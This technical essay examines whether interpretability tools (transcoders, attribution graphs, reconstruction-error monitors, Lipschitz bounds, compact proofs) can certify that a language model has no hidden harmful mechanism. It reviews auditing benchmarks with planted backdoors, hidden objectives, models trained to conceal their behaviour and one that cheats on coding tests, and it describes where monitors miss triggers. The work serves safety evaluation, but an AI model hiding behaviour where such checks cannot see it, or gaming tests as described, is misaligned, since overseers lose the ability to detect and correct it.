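A monitor for untried prompts would most likely use reconstruction error or an energy score, which require only the model's activations and a dictionary. Measuring error influence also requires an attribution graph, which takes more computation to build when more features are active. A developer can use the first two measures to detect that something is unusual, but not to tell whether it affects the output. The developer might therefore remove the error terms on flagged prompts and check whether the response changes.

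Different measures can also flag different prompts. On text with typos in a fifth of the words, Suresh and colleagues found almost no correlation between their energy score and two standard measures of how unusual an input is, with coefficients below 0.09 in absolute value. A monitor could therefore combine several measures, but each would add false alarms.

Flagging every prompt that activates a rare feature would flag too many prompts. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal removed from Llama's layer 30 pool every feature that appeared fewer than 10 times in the 2.24 million calibration tokens. About 16% of the test samples then activated a feature outside the pool. When they raised the minimum to 50 appearances, the share rose to 89%. Each of these features is rare, but there are so many of them that ordinary text often activates at least one.

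Even a much more selective monitor would produce mostly false alarms. If it flagged 0.1% of ordinary prompts and the model received a billion prompts a day, the developer would have about a million flagged prompts to review daily. If a trigger appeared in one in a million prompts and always raised the error enough to be flagged, about 1,000 of those flags would be real. But if the trigger consisted of ordinary words that the dictionary reconstructs well, nearly all of its 1,000 daily occurrences would be among the 999 million prompts the monitor didn't flag.

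## What it takes to turn a small error into a guaranteed limit

Monitoring can catch a problem only once it appears. To guarantee in advance that a small error term has a small effect, an evaluator needs to know how much the rest of the model can amplify the error. Neither the graph scores nor the reconstruction error provides this information. Shi and colleagues note that the two measure different omissions, and that nobody has established how to convert a share of variance into an effect on outputs.

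### The missing premise

Let $x$ be the residual stream after some layer, $F(x)$ the logits that the rest of the original model computes from it, and $e$ the error's contribution to $x$. The evaluator needs a number $L$ for which

$$\|F(x) - F(x - e)\| \le L\,\|e\|$$

A number with this property is a Lipschitz constant. It limits how far the output can move for each unit of movement in the input, and it has to hold for every pair of points in the region the claim covers. That region must include the activations with and without the error, on every relevant prompt.

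With such a constant, an evaluator could calculate a size below which no error can change a given output. Suppose the most likely token leads every other token by at least 3 logits, and a unit of error can change any of these leads by at most 2. Then no error shorter than 1.5 can change which token comes first. Experiments cannot establish $L$. If the largest effect an evaluator has observed is 2 logits per unit of error, $L$ is at least 2, but an untested error could have a larger effect.

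For a single simple layer, the constant follows from the weights. Take $F(x) = \text{ReLU}(Wx + b)$, where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero and leaves the others unchanged. ReLU never moves two numbers further apart, so

$$\|F(x) - F(x - e)\| \le \|(Wx + b) - (W(x - e) + b)\| = \|We\| \le \sigma_{max}\,\|e\|$$

where $\sigma_{max}$ is the largest singular value of $W$, the most that the matrix can stretch any vector. If $\sigma_{max}$ is 3, an error of length 2 changes the output by at most 6. The change is exactly 6 if the error points in the direction that $W$ stretches most and every neuron stays active, so nobody can lower the limit without knowing more about the error or the activations.

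### From one layer to twenty

When one layer feeds another, their constants multiply. An error that grows by a factor of at most 1.5 in each layer can grow by a factor of at most $1.5^{20}$, or about 3,300, over 20 layers. The error vector of length 22.4 from the earlier direction example could then change the output by up to about 74,000. Since logits usually differ by far less than this, the limit is useless. Errors of the same length at the input to every layer would roughly triple the limit.

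To guarantee that a lead of 0.1 logits survives, the error at the first layer would have to be shorter than 0.1/3,300, or about 0.00003. For an activation of length 100, the squared error would then be about $10^{-13}$ of the activation's squared length. For Claude 3.5 Haiku's largest transcoder, that fraction is 0.217.

The product is usually much too large, because reaching it would require every layer to stretch the error as much as it can and the error leaving each layer to point in the next layer's most sensitive direction. Residual connections can add to the overestimate. A layer that adds $f(x)$ to $x$ has a constant of at most 1 plus the constant of $f$. If $f(x) = -0.3x$, the layer shrinks every error to 0.7 of its length, but this rule gives a constant of 1.3. Over 20 such layers, the true factor is about 0.0008 and the calculated limit is about 190.

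Some parts of a transformer have no useful constant that holds everywhere. Attention scores and gated MLPs multiply signals together, so the same error has a larger effect when the activations are larger, and an evaluator must first prove how large they can get. A JumpReLU feature has no finite constant near its threshold, because an arbitrarily small change can switch it on at a substantial value. This doesn't affect $F$, which uses the original model's layers, but the same argument fails for a replacement model built from such features.

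### Global, local and directional constants

A constant that covers fewer cases can be much smaller. For example, a neuron that outputs $40 \times \text{ReLU}(z - 1.5)$ has a global constant of 40, which covers every input. If $z$ is 0 and no error exceeds 1, the neuron stays off, so the local constant for that region is 0. If $z$ is 1, an error of 1 can raise $z$ to 2, which turns the neuron on and raises its output to 20, so the local constant is 40 again.

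The neuron's slope is zero at $z = 1$ but 40 at a nearby point. An evaluator therefore can't get a local constant from the gradient at one activation, and has to find the steepest slope anywhere in the region. This is harder to compute, and the result doesn't apply to prompts whose activations fall outside the region.

Constants can also depend on the direction of the error. If an output equals $10z_1 + 0.1z_2$, its ordinary constant is about 10, but an error of length 1 along $z_2$ changes the output by only 0.1. The evaluator doesn't need a directional constant for a single prompt with a known error vector, because they can remove the error and observe the result. A directional constant is useful for a whole class of prompts, but the evaluator then has to prove that the errors on all of them avoid the sensitive directions.

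### One named output or all harm

A limit is easier to obtain for one named output than for all harmful ones. Suppose an evaluator is concerned that a model will choose an insecure function over a safe alternative, and each is a single token. After the last layer's normalisation, the difference between the two tokens' logits is a linear function of the residual stream. The final step's constant is then the length of a single vector, the difference between the two tokens' output weights. The evaluator only has to prove that the insecure token's logit stays below the safe token's.

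No comparable formula exists for "writes insecure code". With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, there are more than 10^2,500 possible 500-token replies, and whether a program is insecure may depend on how someone uses it. A classifier could serve as the definition, but the guarantee would then cover only what the classifier labels as harmful.

An evaluator could avoid defining harm by proving that removing the errors never changes any token. Any harm the model did would then have to come from the features. But the proof would have to hold at every step of a reply, including steps where two tokens are nearly tied. The evaluator would also still have to recognise a harmful computation among the features.

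### A theorem about concept-based explanations

Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, prove a version of the missing premise. They split a model into a first part, which turns an input into an activation, and a head, which turns the activation into an output. An autoencoder expresses the activation as a set of concepts and reconstructs it. If the head has a Lipschitz constant $L_g$, then

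$$\text{output error} \le L_g \times \text{reconstruction error}$$

Each error is a root mean square over a distribution of inputs, meaning the square root of the average squared length of the error. The proof applies the Lipschitz inequality to each input separately, then averages over the inputs.

The theorem also limits what Kůr and colleagues call model completeness error, the smallest error any function could achieve when predicting the model's outputs from the concepts. This error is unrelated to the completeness score of an attribution graph. Since the head applied to the reconstruction is one such function, the smallest error can't be larger than the output error. A low value means the concepts retain enough information to predict the outputs, but not that the model uses the concepts in the same way.

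A further result concerns attributions, which divide an output among the concepts. When the decoder and head are both affine (linear apart from a constant), the contributions and a baseline sum exactly to the output computed from the reconstruction. A curved function breaks this equality. The root mean square discrepancy is then at most

$$M\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\|C(x)\|^4}$$

where $C(x)$ is the list of concept activations for input $x$ and $M$ limits how fast the gradient can change. Applying softmax to convert logits into probabilities generally introduces curvature, so contributions that sum to a logit don't generally sum to a probability. The limit on output error survives this last step, because softmax never increases the distance between two sets of logits.

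Kůr and colleagues tested the bounds on ResNet-50, an image classifier, using five methods for finding concepts. They split the model near its end, where the head is affine and its constant is easy to calculate. With the split just before the final layer, the actual output error was about a quarter of the bound, mainly because the reconstruction errors lay mostly outside the directions to which the head is most sensitive. At an earlier split, where the head averages over 49 image locations, the output error was about a tenth of the bound because errors at different locations partly cancelled.

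The curvature bound was much looser. With a nonlinear decoder, the contributions missed the reconstructed output by 4.5 or less on average, while the bound was between about 1,700 and 2,700. Kůr and colleagues had to estimate $M$ from sampled pairs of points, which can only underestimate it, so the bounds they computed are not strictly guarantees.

The theorem about output error applies in principle to any model with a finite $L_g$, including a language model, but the evaluator must find that constant. If the head contains 20 transformer layers, the obvious candidate is again the product of their constants. The theorem also limits only an average, so, like the expected-loss certificate, it cannot rule out rare harm.

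### Certifying the error on nearby inputs

A Lipschitz constant limits the effect of an error of known length. For prompts nobody has run, the evaluator also needs a limit on the error's length. Ladner and Althoff (2026) calculate such limits for transcoders and sparse autoencoders, mainly on GPT-2, in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*.

Ladner and Althoff start from a sentence and variants of it with words replaced by synonyms, then construct a continuous region of activations around these. A verification program passes the whole region through the original MLP and the transcoder at once. At each nonlinear step, it replaces the exact set of possible results with a simpler shape that is guaranteed to contain them all. The output is a number $\delta$ that no coordinate of the error can exceed anywhere in the region. They also search the region for the largest error they can find,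 so the true maximum lies between that error and $\delta$.

For the autoencoder at GPT-2's layer 1, $\delta$ was typically below 1. GPT-2's activations have 768 coordinates, so a limit of 1 on each still allows an error with a length of up to $\sqrt{768}$, or about 28. The limits were larger in later layers, and generally larger for transcoders than for autoencoders. The largest errors found by searching also rose in later layers, so the verifier's conservative estimates don't explain the increase.

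Training can tighten the limits. Ladner and Althoff retrained the layer 6 autoencoder with a penalty on the worst error the verifier could not rule out, which reduced $\delta$ by about 90% and the number of active features by 81%, to about 14 on average. But only two or three of a sentence's 20 strongest features were certain to stay among the top 20 throughout the region. Ladner and Althoff attribute this partly to GPT-2, which changed its predicted next token for 21% of the sentences in which they replaced a single word.

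These certificates cover one layer at a time. To cover a whole model, the verifier would have to show that every activation leaving one block falls inside the region it checked for the next. At layer 6, the region was about five times too small. A verifier can pass regions through attention layers, but they often grow too large to be informative. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), a related project, develops provable guarantees for discovering circuits. Ladner and Althoff describe it as work on vision models.

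Even a complete certificate of this kind would cover only synonym swaps in chosen sentences. Ladner and Althoff also warn that an autoencoder with too few features can match the model closely and still fail to represent an unsafe feature.

### Compact proofs

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) gives a worked example of a global guarantee. It uses an explanation of a model's internal mechanism to prove a lower limit on the model's accuracy over all possible inputs. The model was a transformer with one attention head and no MLP or normalisation. It received four whole numbers between 0 and 63 and had to output the largest. Gross and colleagues trained 151 copies from different random starting points, and these averaged 99.92% accuracy.

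The model copies the number it attends to, and it attends more to larger numbers: an increase of 1 multiplies the attention a number receives by about 3.4. Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies that use different amounts of this explanation. Each strategy is a program that reads the model's weights and computes an accuracy the model is guaranteed to reach.

| Strategy | Guaranteed accuracy | Approximate number of operations |
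|---|---|---|
| Run every possible input | 99.92% | 140 trillion |
| Split the model into three paths and check a reduced set of inputs | 95.31% | 34 million |
| Also group inputs using the explanation of attention | 70.2% | 2 million |
| The same, without a technique for combining limits | 34.9% | 2 million |
| Grouped inputs, with a crude limit on one approximation error | 0.0003% | 2 million |

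Running every input requires no understanding of the model, and it is feasible here because there are only 64⁴ inputs, about 16.8 million. The strategy in the second row uses a mathematical property of attention: if the model answers correctly on certain related sequences with at most three distinct numbers, it must also answer correctly on the original sequence. This reduces the computation needed for the proof by a factor of about four million and lowers the guaranteed accuracy by less than five percentage points. Reducing the computation by a further factor of about 16 lowers the guaranteed accuracy by another 25 points.

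Accuracy falls because the proofs assume the worst about whatever the explanation leaves out. They use whichever value harms performance most, where zero or mean ablation would substitute a fixed value. They also take the worst case separately for different parts of the model, which can combine worst cases that never occur together. Suppose one part contributes $y$ and another contributes $-y$, where $y$ is between 0 and 10. The sum is always zero, but adding the separate minimums gives 0 + (−10) = −10. The technique missing from the fourth row recovers some of this loss by moving the shared variation into one part before taking minimums.

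The same problem becomes severe when approximation errors pass through several steps. A product of four matrices determines the attention from one number to another. One simple pattern dominates this product, with a singular value of about 7,800 compared with 13 for the next largest. Approximating the finished product by that pattern alone therefore introduces little error. But when Gross and colleagues approximated each matrix separately and assumed the worst about how the errors combined, their limit on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the accuracy guarantee trivial.

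Gross and colleagues call this compounding structureless noise, and it applies directly to error nodes. An evaluator knows the length of a transcoder's error but can't explain its structure, so a worst-case proof has to assume that errors at different layers reinforce one another. They suspect that in many cases there is no short explanation of why such errors don't compound in practice. If so, better feature labels would not be enough to obtain a tight limit.

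Better explanations did help where the structure was known. Among proofs of similar length, the guaranteed accuracy tended to be higher for models in which the dominant pattern accounted for more of the attention scores. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore treats compact proofs as a general way to grade mechanistic explanations, and cites later work by Wu and colleagues (2024) and Jaburi and colleagues (2025) that uses the method.

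Even the 95.31% guarantee would be weak support for a claim that a behaviour is absent. It leaves up to about 790,000 of the 16.8 million inputs uncertified, although the model answers nearly all of them correctly. The method can prove limits on any property that can be formally specified, so an evaluator could use it to try to prove that a particular output never occurs. But the published proofs cover a model with one layer and a vocabulary of 64, and Gross and colleagues leave extending them to models with MLPs and normalisation for future work.

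### Accidental and deliberate concealment

A worst-case limit holds however the model got its weights, while weaker arguments depend on the model's history. Ordinary training has no evident tendency to place a harmful computation exactly where a transcoder will miss it, so an evaluator might reasonably treat the error as unrelated to the harm. That argument fails if someone wanted to hide a behaviour, because they would have a reason to place it there.

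*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) proves that planted behaviour in certain image classifiers can resist detection, under a standard assumption about which problems computers cannot solve efficiently. This also limits what certificates can achieve for those classifiers, because an efficient test that passed most clean models and never passed a tampered one would distinguish the two, which the proof rules out if the assumption holds. The proof doesn't show that tampering with a language model would be equally hard to detect, or that such behaviour arises without anyone planting it.

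An evaluator who trusts the developer and the training process can therefore assume more than one who downloads a model from an unknown source. In an intermediate case, a developer might train a model to have low error influence. Training may then lower the score by moving the missed computation somewhere the score doesn't measure, such as attention patterns, even though nobody intended to hide anything.

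### Whether a probable limit is enough

One could reply that safety decisions don't require certainty. Engineers approve bridges and aircraft because they estimate that the risk is low, and a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use) can also rest on such estimates. Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case assumptions about unexplained parts with heuristic guarantees about typical behaviour.

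Treating the errors as random would make the limits much tighter. If 20 errors of equal length reach the same point in a model, their sum can be 20 times as long as one error. If their directions are independent and random, the sum is typically only $\sqrt{20}$, or about 4.5, times as long. Random errors would also mostly miss any one sensitive direction, as in the direction example. The reply therefore depends on the assumptions that errors are not aligned with the directions that matter and that errors in different layers are close to independent.

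The evidence for the first assumption is mixed. ResNet-50's errors mostly missed the sensitive directions, whereas GPT-2's autoencoder errors did more damage than uniformly random errors. Independence between layers is harder to defend, because a feature missing from one layer's dictionary may also be missing from the next, and the model may carry the same information through both.

A probable limit also depends heavily on what the evaluator assumes about rare cases. Suppose removing the errors changes the gap between two logits by a root mean square of 0.5 across prompts. Without further assumptions, a change of 5 or more can occur on at most $(0.5/5)^2$, or 1%, of prompts, since a larger share would raise the root mean square above 0.5. If the changes follow a normal distribution centred on zero, the share is less than one in $10^{22}$. Both figures use the same measurement, so nearly all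 of the added confidence comes from the assumed distribution.

The figure of 0.5 is an estimate from sampled prompts, which would almost certainly miss a rare trigger. The reply therefore also depends on the assumption that the prompts in use resemble the sample and that no small group of them behaves very differently.

For an ordinary failure that varies smoothly across prompts, an evaluator can check these assumptions and extend the estimate moderately beyond the data. A probable limit is reasonable in that case, provided the safety case states the assumptions and the tests that support them. But if someone may have tampered with the model, a planted behaviour could be confined to a few prompts and its errors could be aligned across layers, and a random sample of ordinary prompts would reveal neither.

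## Testing the method on models with a known hidden behaviour

An evaluator who cannot prove a limit can still measure how often the method works. They take models that contain a harmful mechanism, ask analysts to find it with attribution graphs, and count the misses. If analysts rarely miss a mechanism when error influence is low, then finding nothing in a new model with low error influence is some evidence that the model has no harmful mechanism. This approach needs no Lipschitz constant, but it requires models whose harmful mechanism is already known. Researchers usually make these by training a behaviour into an ordinary model.

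### Designing the test

Suppose the evaluator wants to know whether attribution graphs would reveal a model that plants security holes. They train several models to plant them, and give some clean models similar training without the behaviour. Without the clean models, analysts could catch every hidden behaviour just by reporting one in every model.

The evaluator then builds graphs on prompts that bring out the behaviour and on prompts that don't, and gives them to analysts without saying which is which. An analyst who already knows that a model sabotages code for banks will look for bank features first, so their success would be weak evidence of how they would do on a model nobody has diagnosed. For each graph, the evaluator records the error influence and whether the analysts found the mechanism, and can then compare error influence between the cases they caught and the cases they missed.

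The evaluator also has to decide in advance what counts as finding the mechanism. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied Gaperon, a family of English and French models with a harmless backdoor. Certain trigger words make the models continue an English prompt in another language up to 99% of the time. Features in the attention and MLP layers could detect the trigger, but intervening on them gave little control over the behaviour. The features that controlled it best were in the residual stream at the end of the trigger. An analyst could therefore find a feature for the trigger without learning what the trigger does. A strict test would count a detection only if the analyst names the behaviour and can weaken it by intervening.

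### A hidden goal in an attribution graph

Lindsey and colleagues built attribution graphs for a model with a known hidden goal. Another team had trained it on fictional documents about biases in reward models, the models that score a language model's answers during training. According to one such document, for example, reward models give higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. The team then trained the model to exploit some of the biases and penalised it for mentioning them. The model also began to exploit biases it had not been trained to exploit.

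Lindsey and colleagues trained a transcoder with 10 million features on this model. They used only pretraining text, which included the fictional documents but no conversations. On this text, one feature was active almost exclusively in passages about the biases or the fictional study that described them. Yet it was also active in all 100 short conversations they tried, whatever the topic. When they presented the same questions without the conversation format, the feature was active in only one.

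Suppressing this and related features weakened the behaviour. After writing a poem, the model often added a verse about the poem itself, and suppression lowered the probability of starting such a verse from about 48% to 12%. After listing law schools, it told the user to call the emergency number 9-1-1 in 42% of samples and to vote in 56%. With the features suppressed, these rates fell to 6% and 0%.

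In a third example, the model answered "Chocolate" when asked for the best soup ingredient. Suppressing the bias features changed the answer to "vegetables", but the graph also contained stronger paths to "chocolate" from ordinary recipe features. An analyst who stopped at the bias features would have found the hidden goal but missed most of the mechanism behind this answer, so whether the method succeeded here depends on what counts as a detection.

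These results are good evidence that the mechanism is present, but they do not measure how often the method finds such mechanisms. The researchers knew about the goal when they started, and their account of the case gives no error scores. The transcoder's training text included documents describing the biases, which may also have helped. If the model had learned its goal only from demonstrations, the transcoder would have had less chance to learn a feature for it. Lindsey and colleagues warn that their method is quite likely to miss important safety-relevant computation, and that finding nothing should reduce concern about a model only slightly.

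The team that trained the model also ran a blinded auditing game, in which four groups looked for the hidden objective. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, report that three groups found it. Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, write that such audits draw on behavioural tests, data analysis and sparse autoencoders. The game's result therefore does not show how well attribution graphs would have done by themselves.

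### Benchmarks with many planted behaviours

People cannot repeat an auditing game once they know the answer, so later benchmarks use language models as auditors. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, such as flattering the user or subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. They planted each behaviour through either example conversations or documents describing it, and used one of two methods to train each model not to confess, which produced 56 models in total.

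The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with a model and, in most configurations, use one other tool. It then made ten guesses and succeeded if any was right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran each of the 13 configurations 16 times on every model.

With chat alone, the auditor succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It used a second language model to write many varied openings for the target to complete as plain text, and did not use the target's internals. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall, although they helped in individual cases. In one set of models, the auditor found a bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with autoencoder features. With each of three other tools, it found the bias in 14 or 15 runs.

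Sometimes a tool revealed the right evidence but the auditor did not use it. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that produced only the answers the tests expected. The autoencoder showed features for competitive programming formats, but the auditor kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. Either the graph or the auditor can therefore cause a miss, and the evaluator should record which did. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability for safety, says that achieving exceptional gains by giving auditing agents such tools is still an open challenge.

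None of the 13 configurations in AuditBench used attribution graphs, but Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tested them in *Pando*. The team trained 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, by hidden rules. The input had ten fields, such as the car's price and age, and each rule used between one and four of them. Some models explained their rule correctly, some gave no explanation, and some confidently described a false rule.

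An auditor saw ten of a model's decisions, sometimes with the output of one interpretability tool, and had to predict the model's other decisions. The table gives the auditor's average accuracy for models that did not explain themselves truthfully.

| Information given to the auditor | No explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Ten decisions only | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| With attribution graphs | 73.3% | 75.5% |
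| With autoencoder features | 74.9% | 74.9% |
| With gradients | 77.9% | 77.6% |
| With relevance patching (a modified gradient method) | 79.7% | 78.7% |

The attribution graphs gave no reliable benefit. For models with no explanation, auditors with graphs named 58.8% of the fields that the rules used, compared with 59.3% for auditors without any tool. The miss rate with graphs, about 41%, is close to a published miss rate for attribution graphs, but it depends on how the auditor received the graphs. The graphs were so large that Zhong and colleagues kept only features related to the fields and cut the text to about 200,000 tokens before giving it to a language model. The transcoders also came from the original Gemma model, so they may have lacked features for the new rules.

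Zhong and colleagues also examined why autoencoder features were unhelpful. A feature for a car's condition can be active whenever a description mentions condition, even if the rule doesn't use condition. Scores based on these features were no better than chance at identifying which fields mattered, while gradients did well because they measure how much each field affects the decision. Someone looking for harmful features in a graph could have the same problem, since a feature for security holes might only mean that the prompt is about security. The graphs did not improve predictions in this benchmark, although their edges should help by showing what each feature affects.

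### Finding planted objectives in the residual

Wu and Che searched the reconstruction error. They trained one dictionary on four models together, then fitted a linear map from its features to the activations of a fifth model. They trained a second dictionary on the residual, the part of the activations that the map failed to reconstruct. The residual should contain anything peculiar to the fifth model.

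Researchers planted three objectives in a Mistral model and a Qwen model: promoting a fictional dessert brand, defending Ptolemy's astronomy and advocating the Flying Spaghetti Monster. In all six runs (three for each model), the top-ranked feature in the residual corresponded to the planted objective. In the Mistral model, the best match from an ordinary autoencoder ranked 12th. Suppressing the six highest-ranked residual directions reduced the planted behaviour from 100% of responses to zero.

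This shows that an error can contain a mechanism an evaluator would want to find, and that a second dictionary can sometimes extract it. But the residual was designed to collect whatever the other models lacked, so it is quite different from an error node. It was also large. On neutral text, 59% of the variance was unexplained for Mistral and 73% for Qwen. And Wu and Che ranked the features by comparing responses that showed the objective with responses that didn't, which an evaluator who did not know the objective could not have done.

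No published study seems to have compared error influence between the cases analysts caught and the cases they missed, so there is no measured miss rate for graphs with, for example, 5% error influence. Zhong and colleagues have released their models and code, so a researcher could compute each graph's error influence and check whether auditors missed more fields when it was high.

### What a run of successes shows

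Suppose analysts find the mechanism in all 20 independent cases. The zero-event formula then gives a 95% upper confidence limit of about 14% on the true miss rate. With one miss in 20, the limit rises to about 22%. To show with the same confidence that the miss rate is below 5%, analysts would need 59 cases without a miss.

The cases must be independent. The four groups in the auditing game all examined the same model, so their results show how auditors differ but cover only one hidden objective. AuditBench has 56 models but only 14 behaviours. If auditors found the behaviour in every model, the upper limit on the miss rate would be 5% with each model counted as a case, but 19% with each behaviour counted as one.

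Only the cases with a small error term are evidence about whether a small error term limits what could be hidden. If 8 of the 20 cases had an error influence below 10%, and analysts found the hidden behaviour in all 8, the 95% upper confidence limit on the miss rate for such cases is 31%.

A successful method also makes it hard to learn whether error influence predicts misses, because there are few or no misses to compare with the successes. If analysts miss one of 20 cases, there is a one in 20 chance that it has the highest error influence even if the two are unrelated. If they miss three, the chance that those have the three highest values falls to one in 1,140. An evaluator testing this therefore needs cases hard enough to produce some misses.

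The miss rate determines how much reassurance a search that finds nothing provides. Suppose 100 of 1,000 models (10%) contain a harmful mechanism, and analysts never report one in a clean model. If they miss half of the mechanisms, they pass 950 models, of which 50, or 5.3%, are harmful. If they miss 14%, they pass 914 models, of which 14, or 1.5%, are harmful. These results depend on the assumed starting rate of 10%, and nobody knows how to estimate that rate well for real models.

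### Planted and naturally arising behaviours

A miss rate measured on planted behaviours applies to natural ones only if the two are about equally hard to find. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that planted behaviours may be easier to find, because narrow training changes a small and readable part of a model's representations. A behaviour that emerged over all of training could be more spread out.

How a behaviour is planted also affects how often auditors find it. Averaged over tools, auditors succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of AuditBench models, which had learned their behaviours from documents. They succeeded in 22.2% of runs on the hardest group, which had learned from example conversations and had stronger training against confessing. *Would this change your answer?* (2026), which also tests interpretability tools, notes that it is unclear whether gains measured on planted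 behaviours carry over to natural ones.

Planting a behaviour after training the transcoder may make it harder to find with attribution graphs, because the transcoder has had no chance to learn features for it and more of the mechanism may end up in the error. Error influence might then predict misses well in the test but poorly in practice, because a natural mechanism could consist of familiar features with innocent labels, which analysts would miss even though the error was small. Evaluators can reduce this problem by training the transcoder on the finished model, as Lindsey and colleagues did.

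Zhong and colleagues argue that failures in a simple, controlled setting are informative because real audits should be harder. By the same reasoning, success on planted behaviours is weaker evidence than failure. An evaluator could also test models in which users discovered an unplanned behaviour, using analysts who had not heard about it. But there are few such cases, and they over-represent behaviours that were easy to notice.

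### Judging an invented report

Suppose a developer claims that a coding model has no mechanism for planting security holes, and gives the following evidence. On 300 coding prompts, the attribution graphs had a mean replacement score of 0.90 and a mean completeness score of 0.95. The transcoder's squared error was 5%. Analysts found no harmful mechanism in the graphs, but nobody ablated the error terms.

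A mean replacement score of 0.90, or an error influence of 10%, is much better than the 0.61 in the published example, so the evaluator should first ask whether the scores are for the full graphs or the pruned ones that analysts read. They should also ask for the individual scores, since up to 30 prompts could have an error influence of 100% and the mean could still be 0.90.

The completeness score adds little information because it is calculated from the same error nodes. If the averages can be treated like scores from a single graph, the two figures imply an average path length of 0.10/0.05 = 2 edges. That is plausible for a cross-layer transcoder, so the scores are at least consistent with each other.

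The 5% squared error can be compared with that of other transcoders measured the same way, but it doesn't show how the errors affect the code.

If the developer had met the conditions of the zero-event bound, the 300 prompts would bound the share of high-error requests at about 1%, but averages alone don't establish that bound. If the transcoder has no feature for the harmful mechanism, analysts could miss it in all 300 graphs, and more prompts would not help. At two hours per graph, reading them all would have taken 600 hours, so the developer should say how many graphs people read.

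Next, the evaluator should remove the error terms while the model writes code, starting with the prompts that have the highest error influence. They should compare the security of the programs written with and without the error terms, and measure how much the model's predictions change. They should then repeat the test with mean ablation and with random vectors of the same length.

| Result of removing the error terms | Claim the evidence permits |
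|---|---|
| Not yet tested | On 300 coding prompts, 90% of the influence on the traced tokens ran through features from the prompt, on average. Analysts found no mechanism for planting security holes among the features they read. |
| The code stays the same on every prompt | On these prompts, the model can produce the same code without the error terms. Analysts found no mechanism for planting security holes among the features they read. |
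| The code changes, but its security does not | On the affected prompts, the features do not fully account for the code. The evaluator found no effect of the error terms on security. |
| A security hole disappears | On the affected prompts, the error terms help to produce insecure code. The developer must withdraw the original claim. |

If the developer drew the 300 prompts at random and the code stays the same on all of them, the evaluator can also say with 95% confidence that removing the errors would change the code on at most about 1% of such requests. The analysts should still read new graphs with the errors removed. Even then, the developer could not say that the errors contained nothing harmful, because other parts of the model might duplicate the harmful computation, or it might need a trigger that nobody tried.

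If removing the errors introduces a security hole, the errors may have contained computation that kept the code safe, or removing them may have made the model worse at programming. Comparing this result with the result from the random vectors would help distinguish these explanations.

The developer would need to run a blinded test to estimate how likely the analysts were to miss a mechanism. The test would apply the same transcoder design and reading procedure to models trained to plant security holes. If the analysts missed none in 20 independent cases, the developer could report, with 95% confidence, that their miss rate for planted mechanisms of this kind is at most about 14%.
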